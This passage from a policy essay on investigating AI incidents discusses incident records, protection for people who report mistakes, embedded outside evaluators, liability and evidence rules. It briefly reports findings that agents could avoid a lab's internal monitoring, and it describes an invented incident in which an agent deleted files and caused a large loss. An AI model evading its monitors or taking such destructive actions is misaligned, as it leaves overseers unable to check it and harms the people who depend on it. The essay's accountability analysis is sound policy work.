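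Investigators would also need evidence beyond what the lab chose to give them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what records developers and deployers should keep for investigators. An agent's written reasoning can help explain why it acted as it did. Keeping such records costs money and creates privacy risks, since they may contain customers' data.

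Protecting people who report mistakes would help a lab's leaders learn about problems they would otherwise never hear of. An engineer who had accidentally left a test connected to the internet would have less reason to hide it. But the lab or the government would have to let some careless people go unpunished. Aviation limits this by excluding crimes, accidents and deliberate violations from the protection. Protecting whole companies would be harder to justify, because a lab could report a dangerous practice, avoid a fine and carry on, unless somebody had the power to check that it had stopped.

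Outside evaluators working inside a lab could find things its managers would rather not know. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published by Anthropic, compares these staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four groups, including METR. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

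METR has already published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. In October it reported several ways an agent could avoid the company's internal monitoring, and said that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when METR's tests began.

But evaluators depend on labs for access and, unlike bank examiners, have no legal right to stay. Ramakrishnan observes that former lab employees founded many of the leading groups, and thinks many of these experts likely still own shares in their old companies. Under these arrangements, labs give up some secrecy and risk creating evidence for future lawsuits, while the public has to trust evaluators chosen by the labs.

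Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could increase the damages a lab owes if it failed to hire independent investigators, or failed to look for and disclose the harm it had caused. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired investigators could be personally liable. This would make it more expensive for labs not to know about the harm they cause, but only if they lose in court, and some might look for the most lenient investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes to liability law would be enough without regulation.

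The last option is to limit how victims can use a lab's reports in court. American evidence rules already stop victims from using a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was careless. OpenAI's new monitoring would probably be protected, but its published estimate that monitoring could have caught the attack might not be. Schwarcz and colleagues would go further for data breaches by protecting a company's whole internal response, even if it shared the findings with insurers or regulators. The company could then write an honest report without having to give it to the people suing.

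If companies' candid reports were kept out of court, victims would lose what might be their best evidence. To compensate, Schwarcz and colleagues would require companies to disclose the underlying technical evidence, possibly using tools that automatically preserve it as soon as a breach occurs. That seems a reasonable exchange for reports written after an incident. Protecting tests done before a release would be much more dangerous, because a lab could then ignore a clear warning and keep it from the jury.

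In the invented incident, current state laws would have required a report only after the $10 billion loss. The earlier test results were the more useful warning, but a law that covered only break-ins would not have required anyone to report them either, because the agent had permission to delete files. An evaluator inside the lab might have seen the results before the release and published them, which would have given the payments company a better chance of learning about the fault than one paragraph in the documentation did.
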